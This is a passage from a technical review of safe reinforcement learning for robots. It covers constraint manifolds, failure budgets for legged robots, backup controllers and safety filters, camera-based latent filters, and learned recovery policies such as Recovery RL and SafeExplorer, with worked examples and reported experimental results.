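2. The program adds a *slack variable* μ, the distance left to the edge, so that x − 1 + μ = 0. All pairs (x, μ) that satisfy this equation form the *constraint manifold*, which here is a straight line.
3. At each moment the program works out which movements keep the pair on that line, and the policy can choose only among these.
4. The slack may shrink only at a rate that itself falls to zero as μ does, so the hand can approach the edge but not cross it.

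In a simple version, a full outward command moves the hand at about 0.1 metres per second when it is 0.1 metres from the edge, and at about 0.01 metres per second when it is 0.01 metres away. Exploration slows by the same factor. Two more terms cancel any drift towards the edge and pull the robot back if an error pushes it over. With seven joints and many limits, the line becomes a curved surface in many dimensions, but the steps are the same.

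Liu and colleagues tested ATACOM on a physical KUKA arm that had to hit an air hockey puck into a goal. A policy trained in simulation scored on 87% of its shots in simulation but only 12% on the real arm. They then continued training on hardware for 3,000 episodes over about 24 hours, while a second robot put the puck back each time. The success rate first dropped, because the critic's estimates from simulation did not fit the real table, and then rose to 71%. A conventional planning method succeeded on 30% of its shots. The largest violation of any limit during the evaluations stayed close to zero. This is strong evidence that a robot can explore on hardware without breaking its limits, at least for one fixed arm at one table.

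The guarantee requires a smooth formula for each limit and a correct model of how the robot responds to commands. It also requires that some available action satisfy all the limits at once and that commands come fast enough. In a simulated version of the hockey task, with the right model, 0.1% of training episodes still broke a limit, mainly because the controller sent only 50 commands a second and the arm did not follow them perfectly. Models that overstated the arm's top speed generally caused more violations than models that understated it, because the arm could not carry out the commands. An engineer who is unsure of the true speed should therefore guess low and accept weaker shots.

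Moving obstacles are harder to avoid. Liu and colleagues simulated a robot among ten obstacles that moved in fixed patterns at up to 1.5 times the robot's top speed. The robot reached its target without a collision in 87% of trials when it was given the obstacles' exact velocities. This fell to 58% when it estimated velocities from noisy positions, and to 24% when it treated the obstacles as stationary.

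The method also looks only one step ahead. In Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), the method's developers give the example of an animal that dodges each predator at every step until the group surrounds it. People in a busy corridor could unintentionally box in a robot in the same way. Liu and colleagues suggest that a limit on cumulative cost could help with such problems, so the two approaches can complement each other.

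### Where a budget makes sense

A constraint against falling is harder to write as a formula than one for a table edge, because a walking robot can move its trunk only by pushing on the floor with its feet. Several groups therefore train walking robots under constraints in simulation and transfer the finished policy to hardware.

*CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) limits how often Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, breaks each constraint. Its method, Constraints as Terminations, is a graded version of ending the episode at the first failure. When the robot breaks a constraint, the program multiplies all its later rewards by 1 − δ, where δ grows with the size of the violation. If the maximum δ is 0.25, the largest violations reduce all later rewards by a quarter, and a violation half as large reduces them by an eighth.

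Body and knee collisions and hard foot impacts were *hard constraints*, with a maximum δ of 1. Most others, including motor torque, were *soft constraints*, whose maximum δ rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. When every constraint was hard, the robot learned nothing, probably because an untrained robot is always breaking some limit and so never earns a reward.

The physical robot made 40 attempts at each of four obstacles: stairs from the front, stairs sideways, a slope, and a platform about as high as its body. It succeeded in 79.4% of attempts and exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time, or about one control step every four seconds at 50 commands a second. A version that also treated the commanded speed as a constraint succeeded in 90.6% of attempts but exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time. External cameras tracked the robot on a known course, so it had a better map of the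 terrain than it would in most buildings.

More recent work has moved to two-legged robots. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) uses the same kind of limit for Bolt, a small robot without flat feet, and transfers the policy from simulation to hardware. *ECO* (2026) does the same for a humanoid, with a Lagrangian method and limits on energy use. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) includes walking tests on a physical Unitree G1. It also includes a separate tuning study, in which a stronger setting reduced violations but raised the error in walking speed from 0.30 to 0.35 metres per second.

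*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) gives the clearest comparison. The simulated robot exceeded its knee torque limit 13.92% of the time without soft constraints and 0.006% of the time with them. The fully constrained policy broke no hard constraint in 5,000 episodes. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.06% of episodes, or roughly one violation every eight days at 200 episodes a day.

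These results reasonably support using budgets where each violation does little harm. A motor may well survive a fiftieth of a second above its torque limit, and forbidding every such moment can stop the robot from learning at all. A torque limit also has a clear physical meaning, as Chane-Sane and colleagues point out, whereas a reward weight has to be found by trial and error. A budget may suit gearbox wear better than a limit at each step, because the damage adds up over time.

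A budget for average failures is not justified when a single accident can cause irreversible harm. If a robot knocks a person down the stairs, a thousand clean episodes lower the average but do not make up for the injury. Also, the policy in these walking experiments was trained in simulation, so it stays within its budget on hardware only to the extent that the simulator resembled the robot.

### Failures that cost nothing

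All of these formulas use recorded failures. If a sensor misses a fall, then c = 0 and the fall doesn't count toward the limit. Suppose the sensor detects 80% of falls. A robot that just meets a limit of 0.05 recorded falls per episode then actually falls 0.0625 times per episode. At 200 episodes a day, that is 12.5 falls instead of 10.

If the detector misses falls at random, a slightly lower limit corrects the error. But training favours whatever lowers the number of recorded falls, so the misses may not stay random. If the detector reacts only to sudden tilts, it won't record a fall when the robot sinks slowly to the ground, and training may produce more of these slow falls.

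In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a small simulated vehicle had to avoid overheating while crossing a hot area. With ordinary and infrared cameras, it learned to speed up and leave before overheating. With only the ordinary camera, it learned to stay in the hot area in a way that kept the overheating out of view.

Some failures, such as spills, are hard to define by joint angles or tilt, so researchers train a classifier to recognise them in camera images. The labels it learns from can leave failures out. In *AnySafe* (2025), for example, the labels mark only failures that are visible in an observation, so a cracked part inside a gearbox would count as safe. Some of these systems also use a *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts what the robot will sense next. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution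 Failures* (2025) warns that in unfamiliar situations a world model can wrongly predict a safe outcome, so the system can miss even the kinds of failure it was trained on.

Falsely detected failures make the robot too cautious. If a heavy footstep counts as a fall, the robot uses up its failure budget on normal walking and learns to shuffle. A fall label based only on tilt, even when correct, doesn't record whether the robot landed on someone.

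Engineers can check the labels by having someone watch recordings of episodes that the robot logged as clean. If 300 randomly chosen recordings show no failures, then at 95% confidence at most about 1% of the episodes logged as clean contain a missed failure. At 200 such episodes a day, that could still mean two missed failures a day. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 recordings with no failures. The recordings should come from a separate camera, because the robot's own camera has the same blind spots as its failure detector.

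## Backup controllers and the conditions under which they work

When a single accident can do irreversible harm, a robot needs a way to keep bad commands from reaching its motors. A *backup controller* takes over when the learned controller is about to cause a failure, and its task is usually much simpler than the learned controller's. On a wheeled robot it may only apply the brakes, and on a walking robot it may bring the body to a stand. A safety filter determines when to switch. Together, the filter and the backup can support the strongest claim anyone makes about a learned controller, that the robot never enters the failure set, however poor the learned policy is. This claim depends on several assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, and a wet floor can violate one of them.

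### The sets behind the guarantee

Let F be the failure set, b the backup controller, b(s) its command in state s, and f(s, a) the state that follows when the robot takes action a in state s.

The *terminal safe set* T is a set of states with two properties:

**No state in T is in F, and if s is in T, then f(s, b(s)) is also in T.**

Once the robot is in the set of states T, the backup controller can keep it safe indefinitely. For a wheeled robot, T might contain every state in which the robot is stationary on level ground and clear of obstacles.

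The *recoverable set* R contains the states from which the backup can reach T. Start the backup in state s and let it run for H steps, through the states s₀ = s, s₁, …, s_H. Then

**s is in R if none of s₀, …, s_H is in F, and s_H is in T.**

Many states that are not failures are still unrecoverable, such as that of the cart when it was inside its limits but moving too fast to stop. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, points out that a robot's orientation or an obstacle's motion can also make a collision unavoidable. R also depends on the backup. A backup that only halts the robot can prevent a collision only where there is enough room to stop (*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). One that can also steer will usually have a larger R.

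Choosing T for a legged robot takes some care, because a robot standing perfectly upright is at rest but will start to topple at the slightest push. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, Bastani (2019) therefore makes T a region around the balanced position. A feedback controller pushes the robot back towards the centre, and a calculation done beforehand finds how large the region can be.

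### Why the robot stays out of the failure set

If the learned action leads to a state in R, the filter lets the robot take it. Otherwise, the robot takes the backup's action.

Suppose the robot is in a state s₀ in R. The filter accepts a learned action only if the next state is in R, so an accepted action keeps the robot in R. If the filter rejects the action, the robot takes the first step of the backup's path, from s₀ to s₁. The rest of that path, s₁ to s_H, contains no failure and ends in T, and one more step of the backup stays in T, so s₁ is also in R. The robot is therefore in R at the next step in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. Since no state in R is a failure, a robot that starts in R never fails.

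The argument does not depend on any property of the learned policy, which could be untrained and choosing commands at random. A filter of this kind can therefore protect a robot while it explores as well as after deployment, as long as the argument's premises are true.

### Model predictive shielding

A robot with dozens of continuously varying joint angles and speeds has far too many states for anyone to work out R in advance. Bastani's method, *model predictive shielding*, checks only the state that the robot is about to enter:

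1. The program reads the current state s and the learned policy's action a.
2. It simulates a for one step, which gives a predicted state s′.
3. From s′ it simulates the backup for up to N steps.
4. If the simulated path reaches T without touching the failure set, the robot takes action a.
5. If the path touches the failure set, or has not reached T after N steps, the robot takes b(s) instead.
6. At the next step the program starts again.

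The robot rarely has to complete the backup manoeuvre, because the learned policy regains control as soon as one of its actions passes the check. A running robot, for example, might slow down for a few steps and then speed up again.

The computing time grows in proportion to N. At 20 commands a second, a one-second stop means 20 simulated steps. If the program runs out of time, it can treat the predicted state as unrecoverable and use the backup, which the previous check found to work. The simulation must also cover what happens between steps, since a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 10 centimetres between commands.

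Bastani tested the method in simulation on a cart that had to move to the right while balancing a pole. The learned policy had trained on runs of 200 steps, and on runs of that length it kept the pole within its limit even without a filter. On runs of 1,000 steps it was almost always outside the limit, while the shielded version stayed inside throughout. The backup had two parts, one to bring the cart to rest and one to keep it there. Without the first part the cart was still safe but hardly moved, because it could never leave T. (The first part can itself be learned, since the check covers whatever it does.)

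This test assumed that the program had an exact model of how the cart responds and the exact position of everything. The test therefore supports the logic of the method but is much weaker evidence that the method would work on a physical robot.

### What the main filter families compute

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, an April 2026 review, put model predictive shielding into common notation with two relatives, backup control barrier functions and *gatekeeper*. A fourth family, predictive safety filters, goes back to work such as Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*. All four need a terminal safe set and a model of the robot, but they compute different things:

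| Filter | What it computes | What the robot does | What it also presupposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive shielding | One path: the learned policy for one step, then the backup | Follows the learned policy or the backup | A backup that reaches T |
| gatekeeper | Many paths, each switching to the backup at a different time | Follows the learned policy until the latest safe switching time | A backup that reaches T, and a long enough search |
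| Backup control barrier function | The backup's path from the current state, and how a command would change its safety margin | Takes the nearest command that protects the margin | A backup that reaches T, and smooth formulas for the limits |
| Predictive safety filter | A new plan that ends in T | Takes the plan's first command | A controller for use inside T, and an optimisation solved at every step |

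A backup control barrier function works with a margin h, the smallest distance to any limit along the backup's predicted path. For a robot 3 metres from a wall that needs 1 metre to stop, h is 2 metres. In a simple version, the filter picks the command closest to the learned one for which

**rate of change of h ≥ −k × h,**

where k is a positive constant. This works like the limit on the slack variable in ATACOM, so the robot slows down gradually and the backup itself never has to run. In practice the program checks the margin at a finite number of points along the path, so the guarantee also depends on what happens between them.

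*gatekeeper* (Agrawal, Chen and Panagou, 2022) uses the same kind of path as model predictive shielding but searches for the latest moment at which switching to the backup would still work. It stores this path and follows it until it finds a better one. Kim and colleagues prove that, given the same backup, gatekeeper accepts the learned action in every state where model predictive shielding does, and sometimes in others.

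At every step, a predictive safety filter searches for a sequence of N commands that keeps the robot within its limits and ends in T, so it needs no fixed manoeuvre for getting there. It chooses the sequence whose first command is closest to the learned action. If the search fails, the robot can complete the last successful plan, and a simpler controller takes over once it reaches T. When the model is uncertain, Wabersich and Zeilinger surround the predicted path with a tube that widens at each step, and tighten the limits so that the whole tube fits inside them. Safety then holds with a chosen probability instead of with certainty. They tested the method on a simulated pendulum.

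### A robot braking for a wall

A wheeled robot drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second. Its backup brakes at 2 m/s², and the brakes take effect 0.1 seconds after the filter triggers. To stop, the robot needs

**2 × 0.1 + 2²/(2 × 2) = 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 metres.**

A filter that triggers at 1.2 metres stops the robot just as it reaches the wall. Now suppose that someone has mopped the floor and the braking drops to 1 m/s². The robot needs 0.2 + 2.0 = 2.2 metres, but the filter still relies on the dry-floor figure and waits until 1.2. After the delay, 1.0 metre is left, and the robot reaches the wall at

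**√(2² − 2 × 1 × 1.0) = √2 ≈ 1.4 metres per second,**

with half its original energy. The filter calculated correctly and the brakes were fully on. Only the premise about the floor was wrong.

An engineer who expects wet floors can trigger the filter at 2.2 metres, or limit the robot to about 1.45 metres per second so that it can stop within 1.2 metres even in the wet. Both options also slow the robot down when the floor is dry.

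Smaller model errors are common on real machines. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes tests on TOCABI, a physical humanoid robot that weighed 102 kilograms but was modelled at 96. If the wheeled robot were also 6% heavier than its model, and its motors limited its braking force, it would need 1.26 metres to stop and would hit the wall at about half a metre per second.

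The usual remedy is robust control, which means designing for the worst case within an assumed limit. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) requires a backup that keeps the robot in T under every disturbance up to a stated size, which may make T smaller. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) instead learns the model and its uncertainty from data, and accepts states that are recoverable with high probability. Neither approach covers a floor more slippery than its stated limit or its data allow for. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that minor deviations from the model can make a predictive safety filter fail. They add a relaxed version of the search that always has a solution and steers the system back to where the original filter works, and they demonstrate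 this in numerical examples.

### When the other premises fail

The proof also requires a recoverable starting state. Bastani's robots start in T, which is reasonable for a robot switched on while standing on a flat floor. But a hard shove or a reboot in mid-stride in effect starts the robot again from a state that has not been verified as recoverable. From outside R, the filter accepts a learned action only if it leads directly back into R. Otherwise it runs the backup, which may fail. The learned policy might have done better over the next few commands, for example by taking a quick sideways step when the backup can only try to stand still.

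The next assumption is that the program's estimate of the robot's state is correct. If the distance sensor reads 10 centimetres too high, the filter triggers 1.1 metres from the wall and the robot hits it at about 0.6 metres per second, even on a dry floor. *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2019), which includes a demonstration on a small wheeled robot, assumes that the sensors work perfectly within their range and leaves sensor noise to later work.

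*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (November 2026) compares a filter in simulation and on hardware. The robot made no unintended contact in either setting as long as the filter's geometry matched the scene. The filter sometimes held the physical robot at a limit, which never happened in simulation, possibly because the simulated filter had exact positions. On hardware, the filter had to estimate the boxes around the equipment, and the robot's measured pose lagged behind its commands. In simulation, a 5-degree rotation missing from the filter's map kept the robot from pressing its target. That error only stopped the task, but a similar error in another direction could let the robot touch something it should avoid.

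The switch to the backup also has to be fast enough. With a delay of 0.2 seconds instead of 0.1, the wheeled robot hits the wall at about 0.9 metres per second. The delay includes sensing, computing, communication and the motors' response. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on the physical G1, the laser scanner delivered ten scans a second and the controller reused each scan until the next arrived, so an obstacle's position could be up to a tenth of a second old before any other delay. They did not measure how delays affected safety, and they claim no formal guarantee for their learned filter. A filter can allow for a known delay by predicting ahead, but *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* points out that it must then predict the surroundings as well as the robot.

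A backup controller can issue a command in time and still fail if the motors can't carry it out. A hot motor or a weak battery, for instance, may deliver less force than modeled. A safety filter placed before a learned policy has a similar weakness, because the policy may not follow the filtered movement exactly. In *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots*, Morton, Mohnot and Pavone (2026) gave a policy a collision-free arm movement to copy in simulation, but its tracking errors brought the arm into contact with the robot's own body. They therefore added a second filter after the policy to act on joint torques. When a joint fails suddenly, there may be no working backup to switch to. For this case, *Failing Gracefully* (2026) estimates how bad a failure would be from each state, so that the robot can choose actions with milder consequences. For example, the robot might carry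 a heavy load close to the floor.

Finally, the terminal safe set has to stay safe while the surroundings change. A person walking towards the braking robot at 1 metre per second covers another 1.1 metres before it stops, so the filter would have to trigger at 2.3 metres. Even then, the stopped robot can be in the way of a trolley. In Agrawal and colleagues' main example, an unmanned aircraft traces the edge of a wildfire, where hovering is not a safe backup because the fire spreads. The backup instead flies directly away from the fire, and T moves outwards with it. This works if the fire's top speed is known and the aircraft can fly faster. The method also assumes that new measurements never make a state unsafe once the program has judged it safe. Agrawal and colleagues later tested gatekeeper on a physical quadrotor that had to sense obstacles as it flew.

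Predictions of this kind are harder to make around people. *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019) guarantees a correct response to a prediction but leaves the prediction to another part of the system. If the system predicts that a child will keep walking and the child turns round, the guarantee does not apply.

### Why filters refuse safe actions

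A filter tests whether the backup would work after the learned action, not whether the learned policy would stay safe if it continued. Kim and colleagues call this "safety evaluation on backup". The filter can therefore block an action that would have been safe. Suppose a robot approaches a wall and is about to turn left into a doorway. If its next action would leave it too close to the wall to stop in a straight line, a filter with a braking backup blocks that action, even though the turn would have been safe.

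One simulation compared three ways of using a backup controller in a corridor with a small side pocket. An obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly passed through at 3 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed, so the robot was safe only in the pocket or at its goal. With model predictive shielding or a backup control barrier function, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, it let the obstacle pass once, left the pocket as soon as a later switch to the backup would still work, and reached the goal. The task controller was in control for 87.5% of the steps under gatekeeper, 55.3% under model predictive shielding and 28.8% under the barrier function.

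These averages come from five simulated trials with a conventional task controller, and one of the review's authors helped develop gatekeeper. The ordering still fits the proof, because a filter that checks more switching times cannot find fewer safe ones. The search averaged about 11 milliseconds per step, compared with 1.3 for model predictive shielding, but running the checks in parallel removed the difference.

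A better backup controller lets the safety filter intervene less often. A robot that can brake and steer, for example, can recover from more states than one that can only brake. If the filter still intervenes too often, engineers may loosen its limits or switch it off, which can make the robot less safe.

### Filters that work from camera images

Relying on cameras adds another reason for caution. Filters on camera-based robots often work from a *latent*, a list of numbers that a world model produces by compressing what the robot senses. If two scenes have the same latent, the filter must allow an action in both or refuse it in both, even when the action is safe in one scene and dangerous in the other.

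Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, found a way to measure this from recorded data. They label an action a hazard if it leads to a collision, either directly or while the backup brakes, and safe otherwise. Then they group similar latents and actions into cells and calculate

**overlap = (safe actions in cells that also contain a hazard) / (all safe actions).**

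If a cell contains 90 safe actions and 10 hazards, a filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse the hazards only by also refusing the 90 safe actions. If such a filter accepts no recorded hazard, it therefore refuses a share of safe actions at least as large as the overlap.

Their test used a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze, with a block in a random position that only the camera could detect. When the filter refused an action, the ball braked. They compared three ways of using the safety labels:

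| What the labels train | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier added to an unchanged world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| The world model itself, along with its usual training | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| A separate image encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision, versus 7% with the separate encoder. The other two filters had lower collision rates, 4% and 1%, partly because they stopped the ball before it got far.

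The refusal rates are comparable because Mootz and colleagues set each filter's threshold to accept about 2% of hazards. They took one hazard from each of 598 held-out episodes and placed the threshold at the 11th-lowest danger score. But the 2% is an average over all hazards, and the filter in the first row of the table met that target while accepting 15% of the hazards caused by the block.

A further test on 600 pairs of scenes shows why. The scenes in each pair differed only in the block's position, which made the same action dangerous in one and safe in the other. The first filter made the same decision in both scenes of every pair. The block was visible in the images, but the world model had learned to predict the ball's motion and had dropped the block from its latent representation. The filter using the separate encoder was right about both scenes in 86% of pairs.

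Missing information only partly explains excess caution. A filter given the block's exact position still refused 26% of safe actions, more than the separate encoder's filter did, so classifier quality also matters. The overlap also depends on cell size. With twice as many groups of latents, the separate encoder's overlap fell to 37%, so the overlap is useful for comparing designs at the same cell size but means little by itself.

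The results come from one maze and one world model, with no tests on hardware. The threshold was set using random actions, but a planner chose the actions in the final test, so the 2% bound does not strictly cover that test. Even where the bound holds, it applies to each hazardous action separately, so a robot that proposes 50 such actions a day could carry out one a day on average.

### What to verify before relying on the guarantee

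A deployer should first check which states are in the failure set used in the proof. A filter that prevents collisions with walls may not prevent falls, and one that treats a person as a fixed obstacle doesn't account for the person moving.

The backup needs its own tests on the actual robot. It rarely runs in ordinary use, so a month without incidents may provide hardly any evidence that it works. Testers should trigger it on purpose from the edge of the claimed recoverable set, with the heaviest load, the weakest battery and the most slippery floor that the robot will meet. For the wheeled robot, that means driving at full speed towards a foam wall on a wet floor. As with the 300 clean recordings, 300 such stops without contact would put the failure rate under those conditions at no more than about 1%. In the same runs, testers should measure the delay between an obstacle appearing and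 the robot beginning to slow down. The filter should use the longest measured delay, because an average can hide a single late response.

Testers can use paired scenes to check a camera-based filter. They move one obstacle so that a safe action becomes dangerous, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the filter's decision changes. They should repeat this with the objects that matter most at the site, such as a glass door or a child-sized dummy.

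Someone also has to walk the route and mark where stopping is unsafe. A robot that halts in front of a fire exit blocks people's way out, even though it has formally reached its terminal safe set. On a staircase, a walking robot may have no safe place to stand until it reaches the landing, so before the first step the filter has to confirm that the robot can get there.

The supplier should be able to explain what the robot does when the filter finds no safe command. Morton and colleagues' filters relax their limits in that case so that there is always a command to send, and they describe the resulting guarantees as soft. This may be sensible for a humanoid that would otherwise fall over, but the guarantee is weaker than the proof implies. Monitoring the robot in service can catch some assumptions that stop holding. A new battery, different tyres or an update to the vision software may invalidate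 earlier measurements, and the deployer then has to repeat the tests that depended on them.

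## Learned recovery policies during and after training

The filters described so far need a model of the robot and a terminal safe set, and for many tasks nobody has either. For example, a robot arm has no formula for predicting when a milk carton at the back of a fridge is about to tip over. Several groups have therefore had the robot learn from data how to recover, and sometimes also when the recovery policy should take over. This replaces the proof of safety with an estimate and raises two practical problems. The recovery policy needs examples of failure to learn from, and the task policy has to learn from episodes it only partly controlled. The engineer also has to decide whether to keep the recovery policy on after training ends.

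### Recovery RL

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, divided the work between two policies. A *task policy* learns to earn reward and takes no account of safety. A recovery policy learns only to reduce the risk of failure. For every action a that the task policy proposes in state s, a critic estimates

**Q_risk(s, a) = E[c₀ + γ_risk c₁ + γ_risk² c₂ + …],**

where c is the cost as before, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and γ_risk is its discount factor. Episodes end at the first failure, so with γ_risk = 1 this is simply the probability that the robot fails. If the estimate exceeds a chosen threshold, the recovery policy's action goes to the motors instead. The rule resembles the early abort in *Leave no Trace*, except that the robot only has to reach a nearby safe state and not the starting position.

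A critic cannot predict kinds of failure that are missing from its data. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore caused failures on purpose before training began, for instance by steering towards the nearest obstacle from many positions. The failures were real, but a person chose when and how they happened. On a simulated task of lifting one block without toppling others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough, and performance dropped sharply with fewer.

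Takeovers also complicate the task policy's training, because the robot carries out an action that the task policy did not propose. The program deals with this by *relabelling*, which means storing the outcome under the proposed action, as if the takeover were part of the robot's physics. Without relabelling, the robot rarely completed the block task.

The hardware test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, expensive arms. Using images from an overhead camera, the arm had to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by dividing its successes by its violations, after adding one to each count. Their method scored about three times as high as the next best, which is encouraging but thin evidence because each method had only three runs. In six simulated tasks, the advantage ranged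 from 2 to 20 times.

In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery failed. A more sensitive critic might have given the recovery policy more time, but the policy's ability to recover was often the limiting factor. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that where recovery is hard to learn, the critic could trigger a request for human help.

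### Google's legged robot

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues at Google, 2022) replaced the risk critic with limits on the robot's posture and speed. On a 12.7-kilogram Unitree A1, the backup took over when the trunk sank below 20 centimetres or rose above 30, tilted by more than about 15 degrees, or moved sideways or rolled too fast. The researchers tuned these limits on the physical robot while it followed a random policy. The published fall counts cover the training sessions, so they would not include any falls during that tuning.

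If the backup returns control as soon as the robot is inside the limits, the learned policy may immediately cross them again. In simulation, the program returned control only if an approximate model of the robot's body predicted that the learned policy would stay inside the limits for the next few steps. Looking 20 steps ahead, about a third of a second, cut the falls in one task from 551 to 204 and nearly doubled the number of steps under the backup. The physical robot could not compute these predictions fast enough, so its backup kept control for one second each time.

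The robot trained on three tasks, with these results on hardware:

- It learned a walk that used 34% less energy than its standard trot, in 45 minutes of training without a fall. The backup controlled about 20% of the steps at first and almost none at the end.
- It learned a "catwalk" with its left and right feet only 9 centimetres apart, in 29 minutes, also without a fall.
- It practised balancing on two diagonal legs for 28 minutes, starting from a policy trained in simulation. Yang (2022), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, counts four falls. The backup's share of the steps dropped from 82.5% to 67.5%.

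This is good evidence that a takeover can prevent falls on a real legged robot, though two features of the set-up made the job easier. The learned policy chose only the rhythm of the steps and the position of the feet, and a conventional controller worked out the motor torques. Smith and colleagues' A1, by contrast, explored with all 12 joint angles. The backup on the physical robot was also a conventional controller, so the result supports takeovers in general more than learned recovery. The team had trained a recovery policy as well, but the conventional controller worked better on hardware, possibly because it had fewer settings that could be wrong outside the simulator.

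Yang, Zhang and colleagues also tried Recovery RL on the catwalk. The robot did not fall with either method in the first round of training, but Recovery RL's recovery policy controlled 75.6% of the steps, compared with 6.8% under the posture limits. Recovery RL's critic had learned in simulation from a policy that failed as often as it could, so it overestimated the risk on the real robot and left it little chance to practise.

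### Why data from two controllers mislead the learner

*SafeExplorer* (July 2026) addresses a problem that takeovers cause for a popular class of learning methods. One such method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), collects fresh episodes with the current policy, works out which actions led to higher returns, and makes those actions more likely. This calculation assumes that the current policy chose every action, which isn't true during a takeover.

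A small example shows the error. A tilting robot can step back or lean further, and its learned policy would step back 10% of the time. Suppose both actions lead to the same return R, so there is nothing to learn. Each recorded step back raises the policy's preference for stepping back by 0.9R, and each recorded lean lowers it by 0.1R. When the learned policy acts, these cancel on average:

**0.1 × 0.9R − 0.9 × 0.1R = 0.**

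Now a recovery policy takes over and always steps back. If the program records those actions as the learned policy's own, every recorded action is a step back and the average push is 0.9R. The policy changes even though neither action was better. If the recoveries tend to end badly and R is negative, the same error pushes the policy away from stepping back, even if leaning would have been worse. Because one network handles every state, the push can also change how the robot moves when it is not in danger.

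The remedy follows from writing out the probability of an episode. It is a product of three kinds of factor: the chance of the starting state, the chance of each action, and the chance of each resulting state. Adjusting the learned policy's network changes only the factors for actions that this policy chose. The direction of steepest improvement is therefore

**E[(sum of ∇ log π(a | s) over the steps that the learned policy controlled) × return],**

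where π(a | s) is the learned policy's probability of choosing action a in state s, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which changing the network raises that term fastest. *Masking* means leaving the recovery steps out of the sum. Their results still count in the return, so a lean that led to a takeover and then a fall still gets a low score.

The standard correction for data from another controller is to weight each step by the probability that the learned policy would choose the action taken, divided by the probability that the other controller would. This fails when the recovery controller is deterministic, because it has no spread of action probabilities to use in the ratio. Masking avoids the problem because it doesn't use the recovery controller's probabilities. In a simulated comparison, a practical version of the weighting resulted in 40% less reward than masking on one of the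 robots.

*SafeExplorer* replaces Recovery RL's learning method with PPO and counts relabelling as a source of the same bias. That seems too strong for relabelling alone, which should add noise to the update but not bias it. A proposed action that never reaches the motors cannot affect the return, so its contribution to the formula above averages to zero.

### SafeExplorer's results

With masking alone, the learned policy learns nothing from the recovery steps, and on one simulated robot this version earned the lowest reward of all those compared. *SafeExplorer* therefore adds two things. First, it directly calculates the value of the state where a takeover begins. If the takeover succeeds after 20 steps and γ is 0.99, that value is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of the value of the state where the learned policy resumes. If the takeover fails, the value is the discounted penalty for the fall. This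 calculation is exact only if the robot and the recovery controller both behave the same way every time. Second, it trains the learned policy to copy the recovery actions, but only from takeovers that succeeded. During training, the program also gradually widens the *safe region*, the range of heights and tilts within which the learned policy keeps control.

All the experiments took place in simulation. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner that moves in a flat plane, Ant is a four-legged body that moves in three dimensions, and Go1 is a model of a commercial Unitree quadruped. The recovery policies had learned to stand and stabilise beforehand and did not change during task training. The table gives average falls over a full training run, from ten runs with different random starting values:

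| Training method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without protection | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| PPO with Recovery RL's relabelling | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| PPO with relabelling and a penalty, after Google's method | 1,135 | 55,202 | 5,410 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| *SafeExplorer* | 15 | 866 | 830 |

Compared with plain PPO, the new method cut falls by a factor of about 255 on HalfCheetah, 43 on Ant and 21 on Go1, and earned at least as much reward. The 255 is the least certain figure because it is based on a count of 15 falls, which varied by about 15 from run to run. The second and third rows test how the earlier methods handle data inside PPO, not the original systems, which used other learning methods.

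CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had no recovery policy, only a limit of 0.05 falls per episode. Both stayed within the limit on HalfCheetah but exceeded it on Ant and Go1. On Go1, CPO ended at 0.96 falls per episode, 19 times the limit. On Ant, CPO fell about as rarely as SafeExplorer's method but earned less than half the reward.

Removing the bias accounts for only part of the improvement. A version that kept the biased update had 3.4 to 11 times as many falls, but its reward was competitive on HalfCheetah and Go1. On Ant, copying successful recoveries made the largest difference. The full method reached the target reward in all ten runs, while versions without copying did so in at most two.

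### What the reduction in falls depends on

The gains depend first of all on a recovery policy that works. To measure this, the experimenters replayed recoveries from the states into which a trained policy actually drove each robot. They used one representative run per robot, so the ranges are rough:

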